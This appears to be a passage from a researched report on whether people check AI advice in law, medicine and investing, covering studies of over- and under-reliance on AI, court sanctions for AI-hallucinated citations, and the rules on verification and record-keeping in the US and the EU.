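Some people may start checking advice only after an error has misled them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. Bad experiences may make people more careful, but careful people also find more fabrications, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. People may also check less than they report.

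### Investors

There is even less evidence on investors. In the FCA survey, young investors gave their views on acting on AI output alone, but they might behave differently with their own money. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who always followed the advice. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk had people review the models' stock scores but did not report how often the reviewers caught errors. In none of the three studies were investors given deliberately wrong advice to see whether they would notice.

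Such an experiment would have to plant errors that investors could check, such as an analysis of the insurer Centene that uses the wrong revenue figure. One group of investors could receive that analysis, another a correct one, and a third only the company's accounts. It could also test whether clients object to a portfolio that contradicts what they told the adviser.

### The cost of checking

An agent's main attraction is often that it saves time, but checking its answers reduces that saving. Suppose a legal question takes an hour to research without help, and reading an agent's answer takes 5 minutes. If checking the answer takes 10 minutes, the lawyer still saves 45. If checking takes 55 minutes, the lawyer saves no time by doing it and 55 minutes by skipping it.

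The rarer errors are, the more tempting it is to skip the check. If one answer in 20 contains a serious error, and the 55-minute check always finds it, the lawyer will spend an average of more than 18 hours checking for each error found. Most of those hours will seem wasted, even though a client could lose the whole claim if that error were missed.

AI has helped more with finding cancers in scans than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests that this may be because its output is easier to check in scans. A radiologist can quickly look at a spot that the software has marked, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred to AI more often when its output was harder to verify.

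People may accept advice even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper suggests they may have done so because the advice was plausible and hard to check, and because accepting it saved effort.

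Staff at a busy institution can have little time for checking, even without AI. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on each debt case, but trained research assistants needed 14.1 minutes to apply the full guidelines. The attorneys receive up to 30,000 of these cases a year, so spending 14.1 minutes on each would take up to about 5,000 more hours. Of the 188 approved cases that Worledge and colleagues audited, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

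Better design can make AI output easier to check. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Highlights keep the reader in the original document, where the evidence is. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) aims to help reviewers check summaries by pointing out omissions and unsupported claims.

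The time and effort of checking doesn't explain every unchecked error, however. Looking up a case name takes a few minutes, yet courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that don't exist (the next section covers the consequences). The lawyer in the county hospital example did a quick check by opening both links, but would have had to repeat part of the research to find the missing notice rule.

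### Ignoring good advice

People can also lose by trusting an agent too little. That may have happened in the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), where physicians with access to the model did far worse than the model alone. Sánchez lists the researchers' possible explanations, which the trial did not test. They include poor prompts, attachment to a first impression and rejection of correct suggestions that contradicted it. The physicians in the newer study by Wu and colleagues also left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions.

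Cusacovich and colleagues found both problems in the same doctors. The doctors chose a different leading diagnosis 18% of the time when the assistant's visible suggestion was right, and agreed with the suggestion 57% of the time when it was wrong. A general warning to trust the assistant less might reduce agreement with its right suggestions as well as its wrong ones.

Specialists may be especially inclined to rely on their own judgment. The study of nurses contrasts its result with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images with AI advice. The dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, but relied little on either. This is sensible if a specialist is usually more accurate than the tool, but if the tool is more accurate, some patients will receive a wrong diagnosis that the specialist could have avoided by following the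 advice.

Beginners can gain a lot from following good advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, and none of the students without one were. But the advice is valuable to students because they lack knowledge, which also makes it hard for them to notice when it is wrong.

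### Loss of skill

A person who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the work and therefore worse at checking it. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, which concerned image-recognition software rather than language models. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

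The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. If the patients were otherwise similar, the doctors were missing an adenoma in about six more patients out of every 100.

The study did not assign examinations at random, though, so the kinds of patients or the doctors' workload could have changed between the two periods. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for several other factors, but three months is too short to show whether it lasts. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year and then have all of them work without it.

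An endoscopist who relies on software may look less carefully. Language models could affect a different skill, because a young lawyer who always starts from an agent's answer may never learn which questions to ask. Schwarcz is cautious about letting first-year law students use AI too early, because they need core legal skills to use it well. The trial with medical students measured how well they diagnosed with a model's help, so it doesn't show how well they would later diagnose without it.

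## Unchecked advice in courts, clinics and finance: consequences and legal duties

When a lawyer files unchecked AI output in court, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes, and a judge who finds one often describes it in a public decision. Most medical and investment advice gets no such scrutiny. Court decisions are therefore the best record of what happens when people rely on wrong AI advice, but a poor guide to how often they do.

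### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in late December 2025, so the number of listed cases roughly tripled in under ten months.

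Readers send in many of the cases in Charlotin's database. Each entry gives the court, the type of party, the kind of error and the outcome. The errors include invented cases, false quotations, misrepresented sources and citations of overturned rulings. Charlotin leaves out cases in which only the opposing party alleged a hallucination. He includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was used, and describes including them as a judgement call. Many entries record a warning but no penalty.

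Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and the 2026 count had already reached 361 by October. For about four in five of them, the database does not identify the tool. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, but ChatGPT could appear most often only because more people use it.

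The total also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the database misses cases. Many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. The number of entries is roughly:

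entries = F × e × s × m × v

F is the number of AI-assisted filings, and e is the share that contain hallucinated material. s is the share of those filings in which someone spots the problem, m is the share of spotted problems that a decision mentions, and v is the share of those decisions that contributors can find.

Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents and 2% contain hallucinations. If someone spots half of the faulty filings, judges mention half of those in their decisions, and contributors find a fifth of those decisions, the database gains 100 entries. If the error rate then falls to 1% but courts spot every case, the database again gains 100 entries. Its rapid growth since 2025 could therefore come from more use of AI, more errors per filing, closer checking, or all three.

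The lawyers in the published cases are not typical of the profession either. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, examined 114 cases and found that they overwhelmingly involved lawyers working alone or in small firms. These lawyers may have less access to expensive legal databases, and large firms may catch more of their own mistakes before a judge writes about them.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

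On 20 June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark lawsuit against his client, Affable Avenue. According to Judge Katherine Polk Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in his brief did not exist, and others were real but did not contain the words he quoted.

Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the errors and emailed Feldman a list two days later. Feldman replied that he had lost access to a legal database and could not verify some citations. He asked MacMull to check a new draft, then falsely claimed that he had already notified the court. MacMull reported the errors to the judge on 26 June.

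Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His response compared lawyers to the scribes of an ancient library. It also attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 decision about invented citations, but the quotation came from a law firm's article about that decision. In August, while waiting for a hearing on his conduct, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case.

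At the hearing, Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and then put the first brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some arguments through vLex, a research tool with AI features, used Paxton AI to check the citations, and then had AI check the brief again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

Feldman suggested that the AI checks had introduced the errors. Failla found this account incoherent and concluded that Feldman had used AI to generate the invented citations. But she could not get a clear answer about when each error entered the brief. A log from each tool could have shown whether a citation was in the brief before the first check.

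On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so the company lost without a decision on its arguments. She had considered lesser penalties, but Feldman had repeated the mistake after several warnings. She found that he had acted in bad faith because he either knew that his methods would probably produce false citations or deliberately avoided finding out. Affable bore the result because American courts generally treat a lawyer's acts as the client's own.

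Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that on 9 October Failla also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work in investigating and reporting the errors. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but the judge cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman worked alone and had limited ability to pay. Such awards give other lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations.

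### A professional tool in United States v. Farris

The cited authorities in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) were all real. Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience and no disciplinary record, represented a man appealing against his sentence for drug offences. A member of Howe's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters tool, to produce the first draft of a brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours and used the same process for a second brief.

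The judges became suspicious because the first file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also claimed that *United States v. Washington* had reversed a longer sentence for a leading role in a crime, when it had upheld that sentence. A second case, *Anthony*, had been decided on a question of counting that was irrelevant to the appeal.

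Howe admitted that he had not properly verified the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred his conduct for possible discipline. His client, who had not chosen the tool, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

These citations would have passed a database lookup. The court warned that even tools from trusted legal companies can produce errors, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues.

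### What affects the penalty

Courts don't punish every false citation. Charlotin's database includes a California case in which a lawyer relied on Bloomberg Law and cited a case that did not exist. The judge denied a request for sanctions because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

In a Louisiana case reported by The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and required a three-hour course on AI. He still granted part of the lawyer's motion, so false quotations don't necessarily mean the underlying argument is wrong.

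A lawyer's conduct after fabrications are discovered can also matter. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the legal statements those cases supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit treated a brief full of fabricated quotations as an abuse of the judicial process. According to Vaquill, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but thought a more forthcoming response would probably have led to a lighter penalty.

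### Faulty rulings by two federal judges

Judges can also sign documents that contain unchecked AI output. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) reports that his order named people who were not parties to the lawsuit, misquoted the law and cited cases that appeared not to exist. The corrected version still cited one of those cases.

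Wingate (2025) later explained in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order, and that his office had issued an early draft without the usual review. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff to attach a printout of each cited case.

Wingate had also removed the faulty order from public view. He wrote that he didn't want anyone to cite it, and that the court would keep a copy. The public could still read the order because the state's lawyers had attached it to a motion. If nobody outside the court had saved a copy, outsiders would have had trouble establishing what it contained.

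The second judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, issued an order with quotations that did not exist. Bloomberg Law reports that a law school intern in his office had used ChatGPT for research. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Neals then banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders and introduced several levels of review.

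In October 2026, an appeals court overturned a later order by Wingate in the Mississippi case and assigned the case to another judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the appeals court called his first order a "botch job". According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), Wingate had described the errors as clerical, but the appeals court thought an observer might question whether the proceedings were impartial. For lawyers, the consequences are usually limited to losing a client, money or a licence.

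### Incidents in medicine and investment advice

Published medical incidents are much rarer and often harder to trace. In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide is toxic in large amounts, and he developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors did not have his ChatGPT conversation, so they could not establish what advice he had received. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning, which makes the man's account plausible.

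In another incident, reported by Fortune in July 2025, a London patient was invited to diabetic eye screening because his medical record wrongly listed diabetes. An AI tool had added diabetes and suspected heart disease when summarising a hospital letter. A representative of the practice said that a staff member had noticed the mistake but accidentally saved the uncorrected version. The tool made no recommendation, but an advisory agent that later read the record could have recommended treatment for an illness the patient did not have.

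Well-documented cases of clients losing money because of a language model's investment advice are even harder to find. The clearest public cases concern older software or misleading advertising, so they do not show how often language models give bad advice. In 2023, the robo-adviser Betterment agreed to pay $9 million after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found misleading statements about its automated tax service. More than 25,000 accounts had lost about $4 million in potential tax savings. In 2024, two other advisory firms paid $400,000 in total for false claims about their use of AI.

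### Why courts reveal more errors

A court filing is usually public, and the other side's lawyer has the skill and a reason to check it. That lawyer can find out in minutes that a cited case doesn't exist. The judge can then require an explanation under oath and publish a decision naming everyone involved.

A patient's record is confidential, and no opposing side reads it. A patient who gets worse may never suspect the advice, because the illness could also be the cause. American law also protects many of hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations from disclosure, to encourage staff to report errors. Medical device manufacturers must report certain deaths and serious injuries, but this duty doesn't cover software that the law doesn't define as a device.

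An investor who loses money may blame the market rather than the advice. Brokerage contracts in the United States usually send disputes to private arbitration. The industry regulator, FINRA, publishes the awards, but they often contain no detailed reasons. A firm that discovers an error can also compensate the client and fix the software without publishing anything. The small number of known incidents in medicine and finance is therefore weak evidence that the advice there is safer.

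Even in court, some kinds of error are more likely to come to light than others. The advice in the county hospital example would not appear in Charlotin's database, because both of its citations were correct. The client might sue the lawyer for negligence over the missed notice, and the court might never learn that an agent had been involved.

### A lawyer's duty to verify

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 appeals decision that Failla relied on, interprets this to mean that lawyers must at least read the authorities they cite, so confirming that a case exists is not enough.

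Rule 11 applies to civil cases in federal courts. In *Farris*, a criminal appeal, the judges relied on the broader professional duties of competence and honesty towards the court. These duties cover the legal propositions in a brief as well as its citations. A lawyer must also supervise staff who use AI.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies such duties to generative AI. It tells law firm managers to set clear policies and allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task. This flexibility is sensible, since a list of ideas needs less checking than a court brief, but it leaves lawyers to decide how much is enough.

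Some courts have added requirements. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule change, apparently in Florida, under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. In June 2026, according to Vaquill, another federal appeals court suspended two lawyers for six months and required their firm to certify its filings for two years. The Fifth Circuit had considered a certification rule for all filers but decided against it. A certificate may remind lawyers to check, but Feldman's brief already carried the certification that Rule 11 attaches to every filing.

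None of these rules directly tests whether a lawyer has found every relevant authority. In the hospital example, the lawyer could read the limitation statute and the ruling in full and still not learn about the notice rule. The general duty of competence covers that omission, but a client usually has to prove negligence after the harm is done.

### What a clinician must be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A federal law excludes software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it meets four conditions:

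- It does not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition concerns how the company designs the software and intends doctors to use it. It doesn't require a doctor to review anything. A doctor who accepts every suggestion without checking it may be negligent, but that alone doesn't turn the product into a medical device.

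The FDA's guidance recommends explaining in plain language how the software works, what evidence supports it and which patient information is missing. Doctors need time to use this information, so software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify for the exclusion. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify, because its users are not health professionals.

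This test is hard to apply to language models. Suppose an agent recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the woman who takes warfarin and links to a treatment guideline. Her doctor can review whether the guideline supports the drug and dose. But the agent may not have based its recommendation on the guideline, and the guideline may not mention warfarin. A doctor who reviews only the guideline could miss the dangerous interaction between the two drugs. The software could make the review more useful by listing the patient's other medicines and showing whether it had checked each for interactions.

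### Suitable investment advice

Under Regulation Best Interest, American brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers must understand the investment's risks and costs. They must also have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given facts such as the customer's age, finances, goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. Registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty throughout the relationship. European law similarly requires firms to assess whether personal advice suits the client.

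These duties apply whether a person or a program makes the recommendation. A firm can't meet them by showing that a model usually recommends sensible portfolios, because they concern each individual customer. In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, one unreliable answer about risk moved the recommended stock share by more than 20 percentage points, which is a reason for concern.

It is much less clear whether the same duties apply to the company behind a general chatbot, because it is usually not registered as a broker or adviser. A young investor who asks such a chatbot how to invest may get the same portfolio as a client of an advisory firm but have far less legal protection.

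### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system, and requires that organisation to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

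In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A tool's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk:

| Tool | High-risk? | Start of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research for a judge | Usually, if it helps the judge interpret facts or law | 2 December 2027 |
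| Legal research for a law firm | Generally no | None |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnosis or treatment advice | Usually, if it is a medical device that needs outside approval | 2 August 2028 |
| Decisions on a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Investment allocation | Generally no | None |

Some tools in the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk classification, for example if they only do a narrow procedural task. But the main gap is that legal advice for private clients and investment advice, two of the three kinds of advice this report covers, usually fall outside the list. The same research agent could be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when the lawyers in the same case use it.

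### Records of investment advice

American securities law requires firms to keep records for longer, although it was not written for language models. Under SEC Rule 204-2, registered investment advisers must keep written communications about their recommendations for at least five years. Brokers must keep business communications for at least three years under Rule 17a-4, and the information they collect from customers under Regulation Best Interest for at least six.

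Rule 17a-4 also lets brokers either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep an audit trail from which the original can be recreated. The trail must record every change or deletion, when it happened and who made it. Both methods protect records against later editing but, like a hash chain, they can't restore an event that the software never recorded.

The record-keeping rules focus on the information a firm and its client exchange. Suppose an agent recommends 60% in stocks after reading five web pages and an old note about the client's attitude to risk. The firm would have to keep the advice it sent and the customer information covered by the rules. No rule specifically requires it to keep the web pages as they stood that day, a record of the model's version or the discarded drafts, though a general record-keeping duty may cover some of this material,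 depending on how the firm used it.

### From legal records to a reconstructed recommendation

The legal duties cover only part of what an investigator needs to reconstruct a recommendation:

| Duty | What it can provide | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | A lawyer who is responsible for the filing | Any record of the research |
| FDA's review condition | A visible basis for the recommendation | The steps that actually produced it |
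| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs for at least six months | The full text of documents, and later the logs themselves |
| SEC record-keeping rules | Advice and client information for several years | Searches, intermediate notes and model settings |

Article 12 doesn't give a general list of fields that every log must contain. A provider could reasonably argue that recording the time of a search and the number of results is enough for monitoring, but an investigator would need the results themselves to check whether they included the notice rule. Privacy law may also give the provider a reason to store less.

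The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time it takes to discover legal and medical errors. Even if the AI Act had covered the hospital agent and already applied, the provider could have deleted the log in June 2027, six months before the county objected.

American courts can penalise parties that destroy electronic evidence after they should have expected a lawsuit. That rule wouldn't help the lawyer much, because until the county objected, neither the firm nor the provider had an obvious reason to expect a dispute about the advice. A law firm that wants to trace such advice would have to require the provider by contract to keep the log longer, or save its own copy when it accepts the recommendation.
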